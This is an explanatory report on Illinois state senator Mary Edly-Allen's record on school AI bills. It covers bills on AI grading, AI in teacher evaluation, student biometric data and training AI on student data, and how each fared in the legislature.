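# Mary Edly-Allen's bills on artificial intelligence in Illinois schools

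## Which school AI bills carry Edly-Allen's name

Mary Edly-Allen is a Democratic state senator in Illinois, an educator by profession, and the sponsor of several of the state's bills on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). On AI in schools, she has mainly supported other legislators' bills. Since entering the Senate in 2023, she has added her name to four bills on AI in schools or closely related uses of student data, and a different legislator filed each one. Two are now law, and the other two had not reached a floor vote by early May 2026.

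She first served in the Illinois House, representing the 51st district during the 101st General Assembly, a two-year term that began in 2019. She has held the 31st Senate district since 2023. According to the biography on the Illinois General Assembly's *Mary Edly-Allen (D)* page, she has a bachelor's degree in education from Northeastern Illinois University and a master's in curriculum and instruction, with bilingual certification, from National Louis University. She is assistant director of the adult education program at Mundelein High School and teaches English learners in the evenings. She also co-founded Foundation46, an education nonprofit.

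Edly-Allen is the lead sponsor of many bills about schools. In the current term, her bills on gifted students (SB1983) and on reorganizing the School Code's mandates (SB1740) became law in August 2025, and she has sought grants for English learners. None of these measures has AI in its title.

### How a bill moves, and what a sponsor does

SB2909, a 2026 bill on the use of AI in teacher evaluation, carries Edly-Allen's name and took the ordinary route through the legislature. Sen. Christopher Belt filed it on 27 January 2026, according to *IL SB2909*, a page on the state bill tracker LegiScan. It went first to the Committee on Assignments, which controls which Senate bills move, and then to the Education Committee, which approved it 12 to 0 in mid-February.

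A bill then needs two more readings on the Senate floor. Senators can amend it at the second and vote on passage at the third. Belt's bill was awaiting its third reading when the Senate recalled it to the second on 26 March to adopt an amendment of his. The Senate passed the bill 55 to 0 on 16 April, with four senators not voting. The House then repeated the process, with its Rules Committee in the role of the Senate's Assignments Committee, and passed the bill 113 to 0 on 27 May. The governor approved it on 10 July. It became Public Act 104-0565 (the 565th law of the 104th General Assembly) and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

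Belt was the chief sponsor, the legislator who leads a bill. A bill that moves to the other chamber also gets a chief sponsor there, in this case Rep. Mary Beth Canty. Other supporters sign on as co-sponsors or as chief co-sponsors, who are listed more prominently. A senator can move from co-sponsor to chief co-sponsor, as Doris Turner did six days after joining SB2909 on 18 February. The record adds the word "alternate" to the titles of sponsors and co-sponsors in the second chamber. In all, twenty legislators sponsored or co-sponsored the bill, nineteen of them Democrats.

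Adding a co-sponsor to a bill takes no vote, doesn't change the text, and can happen even after the bill has passed. Edly-Allen became a co-sponsor of SB2909 on 30 June, more than a month after both houses passed it and five days after it went to the governor.

Two features of Illinois procedure make her record harder to read than it looks. One is the shell bill: a bill with almost no content, often labelled "-TECH", into which legislators later put the real text by amendment. HB299 of the 103rd General Assembly, which sat in 2023 and 2024, began as "EDUCATION-TECH". Miller (2025), in *Legislative Report*, a summary of education bills, described the House amendment that replaced everything after the enacting clause and turned HB299 into a bill on cyberbullying with digital replicas, realistic computer-made imitations of a real person. Nobody searching by title would have found it. (It died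 when the term ended on 7 January 2025, and it is not on Edly-Allen's list.)

The other is re-referral. A Senate bill that misses a deadline usually goes back to Assignments, where it stalls but can be revived at any time until the term ends, which for the 104th General Assembly is January 2027. A batch of bills went back on 11 April 2025, including SB1556, a broad bill on AI in schools. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 1556* lists Sen. Meg Loughran Cappel as the bill's only sponsor. Edly-Allen's SB2121, on the privacy of location data, went back the same day and moved to a panel on AI and social media in February 2026.

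### The four bills

The main evidence for which bills Edly-Allen has sponsored is the list on her official Illinois General Assembly page, which changes as she adds her name to bills. In December 2025, the list included SB1239 and HB3851. By 7 May 2026, it also included SB3735. SB2909 was not yet listed because she had not yet joined it as a sponsor.

| Bill | Subject | Filed by | Her role | When she joined | Last recorded action |
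|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB1239 | Students' biometric information | Sen. Karina Villa | Chief co-sponsor or co-sponsor | By December 2025 | Back to Assignments, 11 April 2025 |
| HB3851 | Cyberbullying, including AI-made images | Rep. Janet Yang Rohr | A Senate sponsor, rank not listed | By December 2025 | Public Act 104-0338, 15 August 2025 |
| SB3735 | Student rights over educational technology; biometric information | Sen. Robert Martwick | Chief co-sponsor or co-sponsor | Between 11 March and 7 May 2026 | To the AI and Social Media panel, 25 February 2026 |
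| SB2909 | AI in teacher evaluation | Sen. Christopher Belt | Co-sponsor | 30 June 2026 | Public Act 104-0565, 10 July 2026 |

For SB1239 and SB3735 the last actions are those on her list at 7 May 2026.

The role column is vague because the legislature's lists name only one chief sponsor for each bill, the one in the chamber where it began, and don't give anyone else's role. If a Senate bill is listed under another senator, Edly-Allen must have had one of two supporting roles. But she may have led a House bill through the Senate without being listed as its chief sponsor. For example, her list puts HB4577, on play-based learning in kindergarten, under Rep. Laura Faver Dias, but a 5 May 2026 headline in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Senator Mary Edly-Allen News* (2026) calls a play-based learning measure, apparently the same one, an "Edly-Allen measure". Her list therefore shows that Yang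 Rohr led HB3851 in the House, but not whether Edly-Allen led it in the Senate or simply signed on.

The date Edly-Allen joined SB3735 is an inference from her list of bills. The list did not include SB3735 when its latest entries were from 11 March 2026, but it did on 7 May. She therefore joined after the Senate had sent the bill to the AI and Social Media panel, and it had gone no further by 7 May.

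The table includes SB1239 under a broad definition of a school AI bill. Judging by its title, the bill is about student privacy and biometric information, which is data taken from a person's body to identify them, such as a fingerprint or a face scan. It is included because SB3735 covers the same subject along with students' rights over technology. A count limited to bills that clearly center on AI would leave it out.

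SB2909 is the most direct of the four, though it concerns teachers' working conditions more than pupils' use of chatbots. According to LegiScan's summary, it bars evaluators from using AI tools to assign a numerical score or qualitative rating to any component of a teacher's evaluation, or for any evaluation task that requires professional judgment. Evaluators may still use AI to support administrative tasks.

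Much will depend on how administrators distinguish judgment from administration. Using AI to schedule a classroom observation is presumably permitted. Using it to turn an evaluator's rough notes into written feedback is a harder case, since choosing what to praise or criticize is a large part of the judgment. The Illinois House Democrats' press release *Canty passes measure protecting teachers from AI-based evaluations* (2026) took the broader view, describing the bill as preventing school administrators from using AI to write teacher evaluations. In it, Canty argued that teachers deserve fair evaluations and that AI would force them to conform to a "generic and even inhuman standard".

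Edly-Allen's late signature on SB2909 is a public endorsement of a measure that had passed without a vote against it in either chamber. It cannot have shaped the text or helped the bill through. (She did file a teacher evaluation bill of her own, SB1850, in 2025. Its title, "SCH CD-TEACHER EVALUATION PLAN", has nothing about AI in it, and it went back to Assignments in April of that year.)

By 7 May 2026, Edly-Allen's name was on more than 400 bills from the current term, on subjects including radon testing and hospice care. Her name on a school AI bill is good evidence that she supports it but rather weak evidence that she worked on it.

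Two further bills on her list come close to the subject. HB2696, from Rep. Anne Stava, deals with covered information, the student data that Illinois protects when companies run online services for schools. Its title doesn't mention AI. It reached the Senate and went to Assignments on 23 April 2025. SB404 is a shell bill titled "EDUCATION-TECH". According to *EDUCATION-TECH*, a page on another bill tracker, FastDemocracy, the Senate's Higher Education Committee recommended an amendment to it on 28 May 2025, and Edly-Allen became a co-sponsor the next day. It was back in Assignments by 2 June. The choice of committee suggests a bill about colleges, and nothing in the title or the recorded actions connects it with AI, so this evidence doesn't justify counting it as an AI bill.

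### The 103rd General Assembly

The Illinois General Assembly's list of her bills for the 103rd General Assembly, her first Senate term, has no title about AI in classrooms. She was chief sponsor of six bills on other AI issues: two titled "Digital Forgeries Act" (SB1392 and SB2786), and four on sexually explicit digital images, deception in elections, the use of AI under the state's publicity law, and the protection of a person's digital likeness. All six died when the term ended in January 2025.

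Most of the subjects became law in 2023 and 2024 through four House bills with the same short titles, on digital forgeries, explicit images, publicity and digital likeness. Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz led them in the House, and all four are also on Edly-Allen's list. Edly-Allen's early interest in AI was therefore in fake images and stolen likenesses, the part of the subject closest to the cyberbullying bill she later supported.

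As HB299 illustrates, a bill's title is limited evidence of what the bill contains. Five bills on the 103rd list are titled only "EDUCATION-TECH", and three of those became law. One of them could contain a provision on AI that its title doesn't mention.

### School AI bills without her name

Several better-known Illinois measures on AI in education do not carry Edly-Allen's name. SB416, which would bar teachers from using AI to grade students' work, is the most likely to cause confusion because Martwick leads both it and SB3735, and the two overlap in subject. The Senate passed SB416 under the title *Student Educational Technology Rights Act*, which reflects that overlap. The Illinois Senate Democrats announced the vote in *Martwick's measure to keep artificial intelligence from grading student work passes*. Edly-Allen's name is on SB3735, which was still in committee in May, but not on SB416.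 LegiScan's *Legislative Research* page for SB416 listed nine senators and one representative as sponsors as of 19 June 2026, and she was not among them. The bill had gone back to the House Rules Committee on 31 May.

SB415, which concerns student data and biometric systems, was not on her list on 7 May 2026. The list would not show a signature after that date, like the one she gave SB2909. SB1920, a 2025 measure, is also missing. The television station WAND reported that it would require the Illinois State Board of Education to provide statewide guidance on AI.

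The main bill on AI in higher education is HB1859, which covers community colleges. Capitol News Illinois reported that it would stop colleges from using AI in place of a human instructor as the sole source of instruction, but would let faculty use AI to "augment course instruction". The Senate approved the bill, but Edly-Allen was not a listed sponsor on 7 May 2026. No bill on her list for that term mentions both higher education and AI in its title, although she leads several bills on colleges.

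### Her own statements

Edly-Allen has said a fair amount in public about AI. Her readily available statements are about the companies that build the largest AI systems, and none are about AI in classrooms, though she may have discussed that in a Senate floor debate or a local interview. She led SB315, an AI safety law the governor signed in July 2026, which covers large developers' reports on catastrophic risk and safety incidents.

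In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, Edly-Allen compared the state of AI to the "Wild Wild West" and called for safeguards before a preventable catastrophe. Capitol News Illinois similarly quoted her on the need for a "road map for responsible innovation". She was discussing critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and the safeguards she has in mind are duties on developers.

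Wanting OpenAI to report its safety incidents does not establish a senator's view on teachers using ChatGPT for grading, even given Edly-Allen's career. The legislators who led the school bills have made the public arguments for them, Canty on teacher evaluation and Martwick on grading. Edly-Allen's co-sponsorship of SB2909 puts her on record as supporting human judgment in teacher evaluation, but does not give her reasons.

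## Human review of grades and the right to opt out

SB3735, the Student Educational Technologies Rights Act, is the bill on Edly-Allen's list that deals most directly with AI and pupils' schoolwork. Sen. Robert Martwick, a Chicago Democrat, filed it on 5 February 2026. Edly-Allen became a chief co-sponsor on 14 April, according to FastDemocracy's *EDUC-TECH RTS/BIOMETRIC INFO* (2026). Sens. Karina Villa and Rachel Ventura became chief co-sponsors the same day. A month later, each of the three was leading a bill in the Senate Democrats' package on AI.

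The bill would create a new Act giving families rights over devices, grades and predictive software. It would also ban biometric systems in schools and limit the use of student data to train AI.

### The rights in SB3735

The Illinois General Assembly's *Student Educational Technologies Rights Act* (2026) opens with four findings, which give the reasons for the bill. Three are about classroom technology in general. They describe online services as embedded in every grade, link students' use of technology to mental health crises, cyberbullying and poor attention, and describe parents who struggle to opt their children out. Only the fourth mentions AI. It describes students who worry about the automation of teachers' traditional work, including grading, and who want to know that a machine's grade meets the profession's standards. The findings cite no survey or study, even for the claim that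 an "overwhelming number of parents" find it hard to protect their children.

The bill addresses parents' complaints about screens and students' complaints about AI grading. Much of it would apply to a school that used no AI.

It declares three rights to be "the policy of this State". Students and their parents may:

- opt out of devices issued by the school, digital textbooks and required reading, and assignments done electronically or online;
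- request that a human teacher review any automated score or AI-generated grade;
- opt out of predictive analytics systems without academic penalty.

If a family exercises any of these rights, the school must provide a "comparable analog version" of what the technology provides. The bill's examples are an assignment on paper, a physical copy of the reading and a paper textbook.

The bill leaves some points unclear. It doesn't define predictive analytics, though the term usually covers software that uses records such as attendance and marks to estimate which students are likely to fail or drop out. The words "without academic penalty" apply only to the opt-out from predictive analytics. The bill doesn't expressly protect a student who gives up the school laptop from a lower mark, although the duty to provide a comparable paper version suggests that the student shouldn't be penalized. It also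 sets no minimum age for exercising the rights and no rule for disagreements between a child and a parent.

### What a family could enforce

A declaration of state policy records what the legislature wants and can help a court interpret an unclear law. On its own, it rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

The language on analog versions is stronger. The school "shall provide" them, which is a duty that a particular school owes to a particular child. A parent whose school refused to print the assignments could complain to the school board and then seek a court order. But the new Act contains no deadline, no penalty for refusal and no express right to sue. Illinois courts sometimes infer a right to sue from a statute that doesn't mention one, mainly when the person suing belongs to the group the statute protects and would otherwise have no adequate remedy. A family would probably have to establish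 that right before a judge considered whether the school had broken its duty.

Legislators can include a remedy in a bill if they choose to. *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Ventura's SB317, on customer service chatbots, would have the attorney general enforce it and let people who suffer damages sue the company.

The right to human review of a grade is especially weak because it is only a right to request a review. The bill does not require the teacher to regrade the work from scratch, answer within a set time or correct a wrong score. A family's best argument would rest on the duty to provide an analog version, which also applies to this right. The analog version of a machine's grade is presumably a grade from a person. A school could reply that every example the bill gives is printed on paper.

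### SB416, the later bill

Martwick's second bill, SB416, has nearly the same title, the Student Educational Technology Rights Act. It imposes duties on school boards but gives students and parents no rights to exercise.

Senate President Don Harmon filed SB416 in January 2025 as a shell bill, and it had no real content until Martwick proposed a text on 11 May 2026. The version the Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, would require every school board to adopt a policy on AI by the 2027-2028 school year. The policy must bar teachers from using an AI tool to assign a score or grade for any task that requires "professional judgment". It must also require the district's approval for any AI model used in relation to students or their work. The district must send all its schools a list of approved models at the start of each year, and again promptly after any revision.

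These are minimum requirements, so a board could go further. A separate clause preserves districts' obligations under federal disability law. Presumably a student whose special education plan depends on an AI reading aid could keep using it even if the district had left it off the list.

Martwick's first draft was stricter with school boards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 416* (2026) gave them only until the 2026-2027 school year, about three months away, to comply, and required the boards themselves to approve each model. The second *Amendment to Senate Bill 416* extended the deadline by a year and let the district give approval, which probably means an administrator could do it without waiting for a board meeting. It also added the list of models and the disability clause.

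The Illinois Senate Democrats described a broader bill in their announcement of the Senate vote than the one that passed. They said teachers could not use AI to grade a student's work and the school board would have to approve any other classroom use. The ban covers only tasks that require "professional judgment", which the bill does not define, and the bill's second amendment had already moved approval from the board to the district. Because the ban applies only to teachers, it appears not to cover a testing company that scores a state exam by machine.

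### One essay under both bills

Suppose a tenth-grade English teacher runs thirty essays through an AI scoring tool. The tool gives one essay 74 out of 100, with a paragraph of comments, and the teacher enters the 74 in the gradebook.

Under SB3735, the teacher has done nothing wrong. The student or a parent may ask for a human teacher to review the score, but they would first need to know that software had produced it, and the new Act doesn't require the school to tell them. The teacher might then reread the essay carefully, or might glance at it and confirm the 74, and either would arguably count as a review. Opting out of online assignments beforehand wouldn't have helped much, because the teacher could still have scanned a handwritten essay into the tool.

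Under a policy that follows SB416, the teacher has broken the rules. The bill doesn't define professional judgment, but judging an essay is probably one of the clearest examples in schools. The rule would apply without a request from the family. But the student would have no right to a new grade, and any consequences would be a matter between the teacher and the district. The teacher might still be allowed to use the tool for written comments if the district had approved the model, since the ban covers only scores and grades.

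It is harder to say who assigns the grade when a teacher asks for a suggested score, reads the essay and enters 74 because that seems right. A teacher who sometimes overrules the tool is plausibly still assigning the grades, while one who accepts all thirty suggestions in ten minutes is not. Their gradebooks could look identical, and SB416 does not require anyone to record or disclose the use of AI in grading, so a district would struggle to tell the difference.

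SB416 would let approved software mark a multiple-choice quiz on the same novel, because marking it takes no judgment. SB3735 covers all automated scores, whether or not they involve AI, so the student could ask a person to check the result.

### The argument from academic integrity

Martwick's case for SB416 starts from the rules in many schools that forbid students to use AI in their schoolwork, partly because it is cheating and partly because students are meant to show that they understand a subject. For the same reason, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement on the committee vote, teachers are meant to judge for themselves whether a student has understood. Martwick said in the statement that the students had initiated the legislation and organized its supporters.

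Comparing AI grading to student cheating can't show, on its own, that AI gives bad grades. An essay is evidence of what its author understands, and that evidence is lost if AI wrote the essay. A grade measures the student's work rather than the teacher's understanding, so it can be accurate no matter who or what assigns it. Students would understandably like the comparison, because a school that punishes them for using ChatGPT looks hypocritical if their teachers use it to mark them.

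Martwick has two further arguments that could fill the gap. The first is that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are prone to "hallucination and implicit bias". Testing this claim about accuracy would mean comparing the models with human graders, who have biases too, and the claim will weaken if the tools improve. The second is that grading calls for "context and care that only educators can provide". Martwick similarly told reporters that education should be "an interactive collaboration with human beings". This second argument would hold even against a perfectly accurate tool. It also fits SB416 better, because the bill bans AI scores on judgment tasks instead of setting a standard for them to meet.

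### Objections from school boards and companies

The Illinois Association of School Boards (IASB) testified on SB3735 and objected in particular to the opt-out. IASB (2026) told its members in mid-May that students opting out of technology completely "creates significant challenges for school districts". A teacher with four students who opted out might need a paper version of every online exercise, and some software, such as a program that chooses each question based on the last answer, has no real paper equivalent. IASB also wanted legislators to wait for the State Board's guidance on AI, which was due in July.

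Martwick gave way on the opt-out, which SB416 omits. IASB called the new bill "a reasonable first step" but still wanted more time for boards to write their policies, which the second amendment provided. On 22 May, IASB (2026) reported that the amendments had dealt with its outstanding concerns.

Technology companies objected to state regulation in general. According to Schweikert, industry advocates warned in committee hearings that state laws would create a "patchwork environment" and urged legislators to wait for federal action. Sen. Bill Cunningham, who led the Senate package, answered that not much was happening in Washington. He estimated that Illinois, California and New York would together cover about 40% of the US market for AI.

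The patchwork objection is stronger against laws that regulate developers, like Edly-Allen's SB315, than against a bill about school policies. (A representative of the AI company Anthropic nevertheless testified in favor of SB315.) But SB416 could also create a patchwork, since each district would keep its own list and a company might have to seek approval district by district.

The position of the teachers' unions on the two bills is less clear. The main practical drawback of SB416 is that their members would spend more time grading. Essays are slow to grade, and the bill gives teachers nothing to make up for losing the AI tool.

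### What became of the two bills

SB3735 never came to a vote. It went to the Senate Executive Committee on 24 February and to that committee's AI and Social Media panel the next day. The panel held nearly 11 hours of hearings on dozens of AI bills that spring. The Senate extended SB3735's deadline four times, most recently on 15 May, but IASB reported that same day that the bill would not be moving forward for the time being. By then, the part on classroom technology had moved to SB416 and the part on biometrics to SB415, led by Villa.

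The Executive Committee backed Martwick's text of SB416 on 13 May by 13 votes to 0, and the Senate passed the bill 57 to 0 on 21 May. Edly-Allen voted for it, according to FastDemocracy, though she never signed on as a sponsor. The bill reached the House the same day, ten days before the scheduled adjournment.

Rep. Maurice West took over as its chief sponsor in the House. On 25 May, the House voted 66 to 29 to suspend its rule on advance notice of committee hearings, which allowed a hearing at short notice. The 29 votes against are poor evidence of opposition to the bill, since the motion was about procedure. No House committee then voted on the bill, and it went back to the Rules Committee on 31 May. As of 19 June, LegiScan listed that as the bill's last action.

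The most likely explanation is that time ran out. The school boards had dropped their objections, and no senator had voted no. IASB had pointed out in May that the House was working on its own AI bills and that it was unclear how the two chambers would combine their priorities.

The legislature had another chance to act on the bills in its autumn veto session, when it considers the governor's vetoes and can also take up unfinished bills. IASB's *2026 End of Session Report* (2026) listed the dates as 17-19 November and 1-3 December. There is no sign that either bill moved. Miller's *Isabel’s morning briefing* (2026), on the news site Capitol Fax, summed up the final day with a stadium bill for the Chicago Bears and the lack of extra school funding, and mentioned neither SB416 nor SB3735. A news roundup could easily miss a procedural step, but House passage of SB416 would probably have drawn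 some coverage.

Both bills can still pass before the term ends in January 2027. After that, a legislator would have to file them again. ABC7 Chicago's *Illinois education officials release guidance on use of AI in public schools* (2026) reported that the State Board released its guidance in July. That removed one reason for delay. When the Senate package came out in May, Edly-Allen said of the bills as a group that legislators would have to "come back and retool".

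### The protections for teachers

Two measures on teachers' work did pass, but Edly-Allen was not a listed sponsor of either when it passed. One of them, SB2909, covers AI in teacher evaluation, and she became a sponsor only after both houses had approved it. SB2909 left the Senate five weeks before SB416.

Belt's original version restricted only evaluators, as the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2909* (2026) shows. The final version, which IASB helped negotiate, also bars teachers from using AI to generate the evidence of professional practice that an evaluator will rely on. Teachers and evaluators must both disclose the name and purpose of any AI tool they use in the evaluation process. Each district's joint committee on evaluation, on which teachers and the district are equally represented, decides how AI tools will be used.

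This comes close to Martwick's integrity argument, applied to adults, because teachers may not use AI to produce the evidence and evaluators may not use it to judge that evidence. SB2909 also requires that teachers be told if AI played a part in their evaluation. SB3735 would not give students the same notice about their grades, so the student with the 74 might never find out.

The published case for SB2909 is more cautious than Martwick's. RiverBender (2026), a local news site, cited concerns about transparency and privacy, and described the bill as based on the view that AI may one day become integral to evaluation but isn't ready yet. That reasoning suggests the ban might be lifted when the technology improves. Martwick believes that only educators can provide the care that grading needs, which gives much less basis for lifting it.

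The other measure, HB1859, bars community colleges from using AI as the only instructor of a course. As reported, the rule would not stop a human instructor from scoring essays with AI.

Edly-Allen's bill on teacher evaluation, SB1850, appears to be unrelated to AI. Unlike Belt's bill, it does not have "AI" in its short title, and it had stalled nine months before Belt filed his.

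## Limits on student data and biometric systems

Illinois school districts may collect students' fingerprints and face scans if they follow a policy on consent and deletion. Edly-Allen has backed two bills, SB1239 and SB3735, that would replace this rule with a ban. SB415, the bill that got furthest, keeps the rule and adds a restriction looser than a ban. SB3735 would also limit how companies train AI on student data.

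### The rule since 2007

The School Code, the main Illinois law on public schools, has covered students' biometric information since August 2007. It defines the term as information from "an identification process" that relies on a person's unique behavioral or physiological characteristics. Its examples are fingerprints, hand geometry, voice, facial recognition, and scans of the iris or retina. The definition therefore probably excludes a camera that detects a gun without identifying anyone and a reading program that only transcribes a child's speech.

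The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0415 Engrossed*, the text of SB415 that the Senate passed, reproduces the current rule along with the proposed changes. A district that collects biometric information must adopt a policy that, at a minimum:

- requires written permission from the person with legal custody of the student, or from the student at 18;
- ends the use of the information when the student graduates or leaves the district, or when the parent or adult student asks in writing;
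- requires the district to destroy the information within 30 days after its use ends;
- limits its use to identification or fraud prevention;
- forbids selling, leasing or disclosing it without consent or a court order;
- protects it in storage and transmission.

A school can't deny a student a service because the family withheld permission. If the cafeteria uses a fingerprint scanner, for example, the school must give that student another way to pay.

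The rule applies to public school districts, with a parallel section for Chicago, but not to private schools. It contains no penalty and doesn't require districts to report to the state. The better-known Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people in Illinois sue companies over the handling of their fingerprints and face scans, but it exempts state and local government agencies, which presumably include school districts.

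### From a ban to an exception

Villa filed SB1239, *An Act concerning education*, in the Illinois General Assembly in January 2025. The bill would delete the policy requirements and bar districts from using biometric systems on students, acquiring or possessing them for that purpose, or hiring a company to run them. It defines a biometric system broadly, as any combination of hardware, software or tools that handles biometric information.

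The bill would have given districts 30 days after it took effect to destroy any student biometric information they held and send certified proof to the State Board. Their contractors would have had to do the same and confirm it to the district in writing. The bill sets no effective date, so under the usual Illinois rule it would have taken effect on 1 January, and districts would have had to dismantle their systems in the middle of a school year.

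SB1239 has no exceptions, so a parent could not consent to a cafeteria scanner. The bill also does not mention disability, which could matter to a student who depends on a device that recognizes the user's voice.

The bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media panel on 19 March 2025, and Edly-Allen joined the next day as a co-sponsor, not a chief co-sponsor, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1239* (2025). She was one of seven senators who joined Villa in sponsoring it. The bill stalled three weeks later without a recorded vote. Martwick's SB3735 repeated its biometric provisions almost word for word in 2026, so Edly-Allen has in effect endorsed the same ban twice.

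SB415 is much more permissive. It would let a district acquire a biometric system for "legitimate instructional purposes, as determined by a school district". The bill doesn't define that phrase, so a district that wants a system decides for itself whether its purpose qualifies. From the 2027-2028 school year, districts could use the systems they have only for such purposes, and only to identify students or prevent fraud.

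A district could also buy a product with biometric features if it disabled them, or if it had "no reasonable knowledge" that they existed. The second exception gives districts some incentive not to ask vendors about such features. But it applies only to the purchase, so a district that later discovered its software recognized faces would still have to obey the limits on use.

Villa added more exceptions on 19 May 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 415* (2026) would count biometric features built into school-issued devices as instructional if they serve identification or fraud prevention, so a laptop that unlocks with a student's face would qualify automatically. Contracts from before 2027 could run to their end, even if they were for other purposes, as long as the district didn't extend them. Districts with such contracts would have to notify families in writing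 of their right to stop the use of a student's information.

| | Current rule | SB1239 and SB3735 | SB415 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring a system to use on students | Legal | Illegal | Legal if the district finds an instructional purpose |
| Exceptions | None needed | None | School-issued devices; older contracts; disabled or unknown biometric features |
| Parents' rights | Must give permission first and can withdraw it | Cannot consent to a system | Current rights, plus a notice about older contracts |
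| Enforcement | The district's own policy | One-time proof of destruction to the State Board | Conflicting terms in new contracts are void |

None of the three bills sets a fine or expressly lets a family sue over a biometric system. The two bans would at least require districts to send the State Board proof of destruction, but neither specifies what the Board should do if a district sends none. SB415's contract rule mainly helps a district that wants to escape a term its vendor insists on.

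### An attendance camera under each bill

Suppose a high school puts a camera at every classroom door. Software compares the face of each person who enters with stored scans of the students on the class list and marks students who match as present.

Today, a school may use a face-recognition camera to take attendance if it has written permission, since taking attendance is a form of identification. A teacher would have to take attendance by hand for students without permission. But the camera has to examine those students' faces to distinguish them from the rest. Whether this brief check counts as collecting biometric information probably depends on how the software works and whether it keeps anything from a failed match.

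SB1239 and SB3735 would end the system. The district and the vendor would both have to destroy the stored scans. The district could presumably keep the cameras as ordinary cameras, but unlike SB415, neither bill expressly allows keeping equipment with its biometric features turned off.

Under SB415, whether a district can use facial recognition to take attendance depends on whether attendance is an instructional purpose. A district could argue that teachers can't teach absent students and that the software saves five minutes of every lesson. A parent could respond that taking attendance is administrative. The bill lets the district decide, so the parent would probably lose the argument but could still refuse permission for their own child. A district that signed a five-year contract in December 2026 wouldn't need to make the argument until the contract expired. If students checked in by face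 on school laptops, the exception for school-issued devices would probably allow it.

SB415 would most plausibly stop cafeteria scanners and security cameras that follow students through the halls. Both are harder to justify as instruction, especially the cameras.

### The case for SB415, and the objections

Villa argued that biometric systems can lead to misuse and data breaches. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement on the committee vote, she added that facial recognition had already led to discrimination that "disproportionately impacts Black and Brown students". After the Senate passed the bill, she focused more on cyberattacks against schools.

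The worry about breaches is a good reason to limit these systems, because a student can replace a stolen password but not a stolen fingerprint. But it supports a ban better than it supports SB415, because a hacker can steal scans that a district collected for instructional purposes as easily as any others.

If an attendance camera failed more often to recognize students with darker skin, it would wrongly mark Black students absent more often. SB415 would not require a district to test for this before buying the system. Villa's statement cites no error rates or particular cases, so it doesn't show how common such discrimination is in Illinois schools.

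The Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement of the Senate vote also overstates what SB415 does, describing it as guaranteeing that parents and adult students can opt out of biometric data collection. The current rule already requires their permission before collection starts, and SB415 calls the right to stop an "existing option", so only the notice is new. Villa also spoke of protecting teachers and community members, but the bill covers only students.

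The obvious objection to a strict ban is that schools may need these systems for security. A district might want a camera that recognizes an adult it has barred from the building. All three bills restrict only systems for use on students, so they wouldn't forbid this outright, but a camera at the main entrance would scan students too. A district could try to configure the system to ignore them, but this may be difficult for the same reason as with attendance.

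Cost is the other likely objection. A district that had to drop a system within 30 days might still owe the vendor money and would need to replace whatever the system did. SB415's exceptions for older contracts and school-issued devices address these practical complaints fairly directly, whether or not anyone raised them with Villa. IASB described SB415 in its end-of-session report without objecting to it.

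The Senate passed SB415 in late May 2026, and Rep. Edgar González Jr. became its chief sponsor in the House. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee on 31 May, the same day as SB416. The Illinois General Assembly's *Edgar González, Jr. (D)*, a list of his bills with entries into August, still showed the return to committee as SB415's last action.

There is still no sign that Edly-Allen sponsored SB415, and neither of the Senate Democrats' announcements mentions her.

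### Training AI on student data

SB3735 would also amend the Student Online Personal Protection Act, a 2017 law that mainly binds companies running online services for schools, unlike the biometric rules, which bind districts. The Act also protects students at private schools.

The Act defines an operator as a company that runs a website, online service or app that it designed and marketed for school purposes, and that actually knows people use the product primarily for those purposes. SB3735 would add AI models to the list of products. The Act would then cover a tutoring chatbot built for schools, but probably not a general chatbot such as the ordinary version of ChatGPT, even if every student in a class used it for homework.

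Covered information is, roughly, nonpublic data that identifies a student or is linked to data that does. The student, a parent or the school can provide it, or the operator can gather it through its service. It includes grades, disciplinary records, search activity, voice recordings and biometric information. The attendance camera's scans would therefore fall under the Act if its vendor ran an online service designed for schools.

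The bill would add digital replicas and data that AI gathers from identifying information. If a writing program inferred from a student's essays that she was probably dyslexic, that inference would arguably count too.

The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB3735 has two main rules on training AI. The first forbids an operator to knowingly let AI train on covered information unless the training serves school purposes or improves the "operability and functionality" of the operator's service. For example, a company that gives feedback on students' essays could train its own product on them, but could not give them to another company to train a chatbot for law firms.

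The exception for improving the service is broad, since a company can describe most training on its users' data that way. The bill keeps the sentence in the Act that lets operators use information to develop and improve their products.

Under the second rule, an operator's AI model may not "train on a student's covered information and retain the training data indefinitely" without written notice and written consent. Read literally, the rule requires the model to give the notice, though that duty presumably falls on the operator. The rule could forbid training and indefinite retention separately, or only the two together.

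The second rule is better read as forbidding training without consent only when the data is also kept indefinitely. The required notice is about keeping the data indefinitely, and a rule against all training without consent would presumably require notice of the training too. The first rule also permits training for school purposes without anyone's consent, and it would make little sense for the second to take that permission away.

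Under the bill, a company could train a model on students' essays without asking, as long as it didn't keep the essays indefinitely. The bill doesn't define "indefinitely", so a company that scheduled the essays for deletion in 30 years might comply. The bill also has no rule on what happens to the trained model. Deleting the essays wouldn't erase what the model had learned from them, and language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

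This sentence does not cover an operator that keeps student data indefinitely without training on it, but other parts of the Act limit that. An operator must delete a student's information within a reasonable time if the school asks, unless the student or parent consents to the operator keeping it. Contracts with public schools must also require the operator to delete or return the data once it is no longer needed for the contract. This second duty has no exception for consent, so a contract could require an operator to delete a student's essay even if a parent had agreed to let the operator keep it indefinitely.

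The consent rule lets "the student or his or her parent" consent and sets no minimum age, so a nine-year-old could apparently agree to indefinite retention. The School Code, by contrast, requires a parent's permission for fingerprinting until the student is 18.

The Act lets operators use covered information to improve educational products if they don't associate it with an identified student. SB3735 would stop them from relying on this permission to train on the data and keep it indefinitely without consent. A company that has removed the names may not know whom to ask for consent. Setting a deletion date would be much easier, so the rule's main practical effect may be that companies set one.

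The bill adds no new penalty. Enforcement would stay with the attorney general, who can treat violations of the Act as unlawful business practices.

These rules have made less progress than the rest of SB3735, because neither SB415 nor SB416 took them up.

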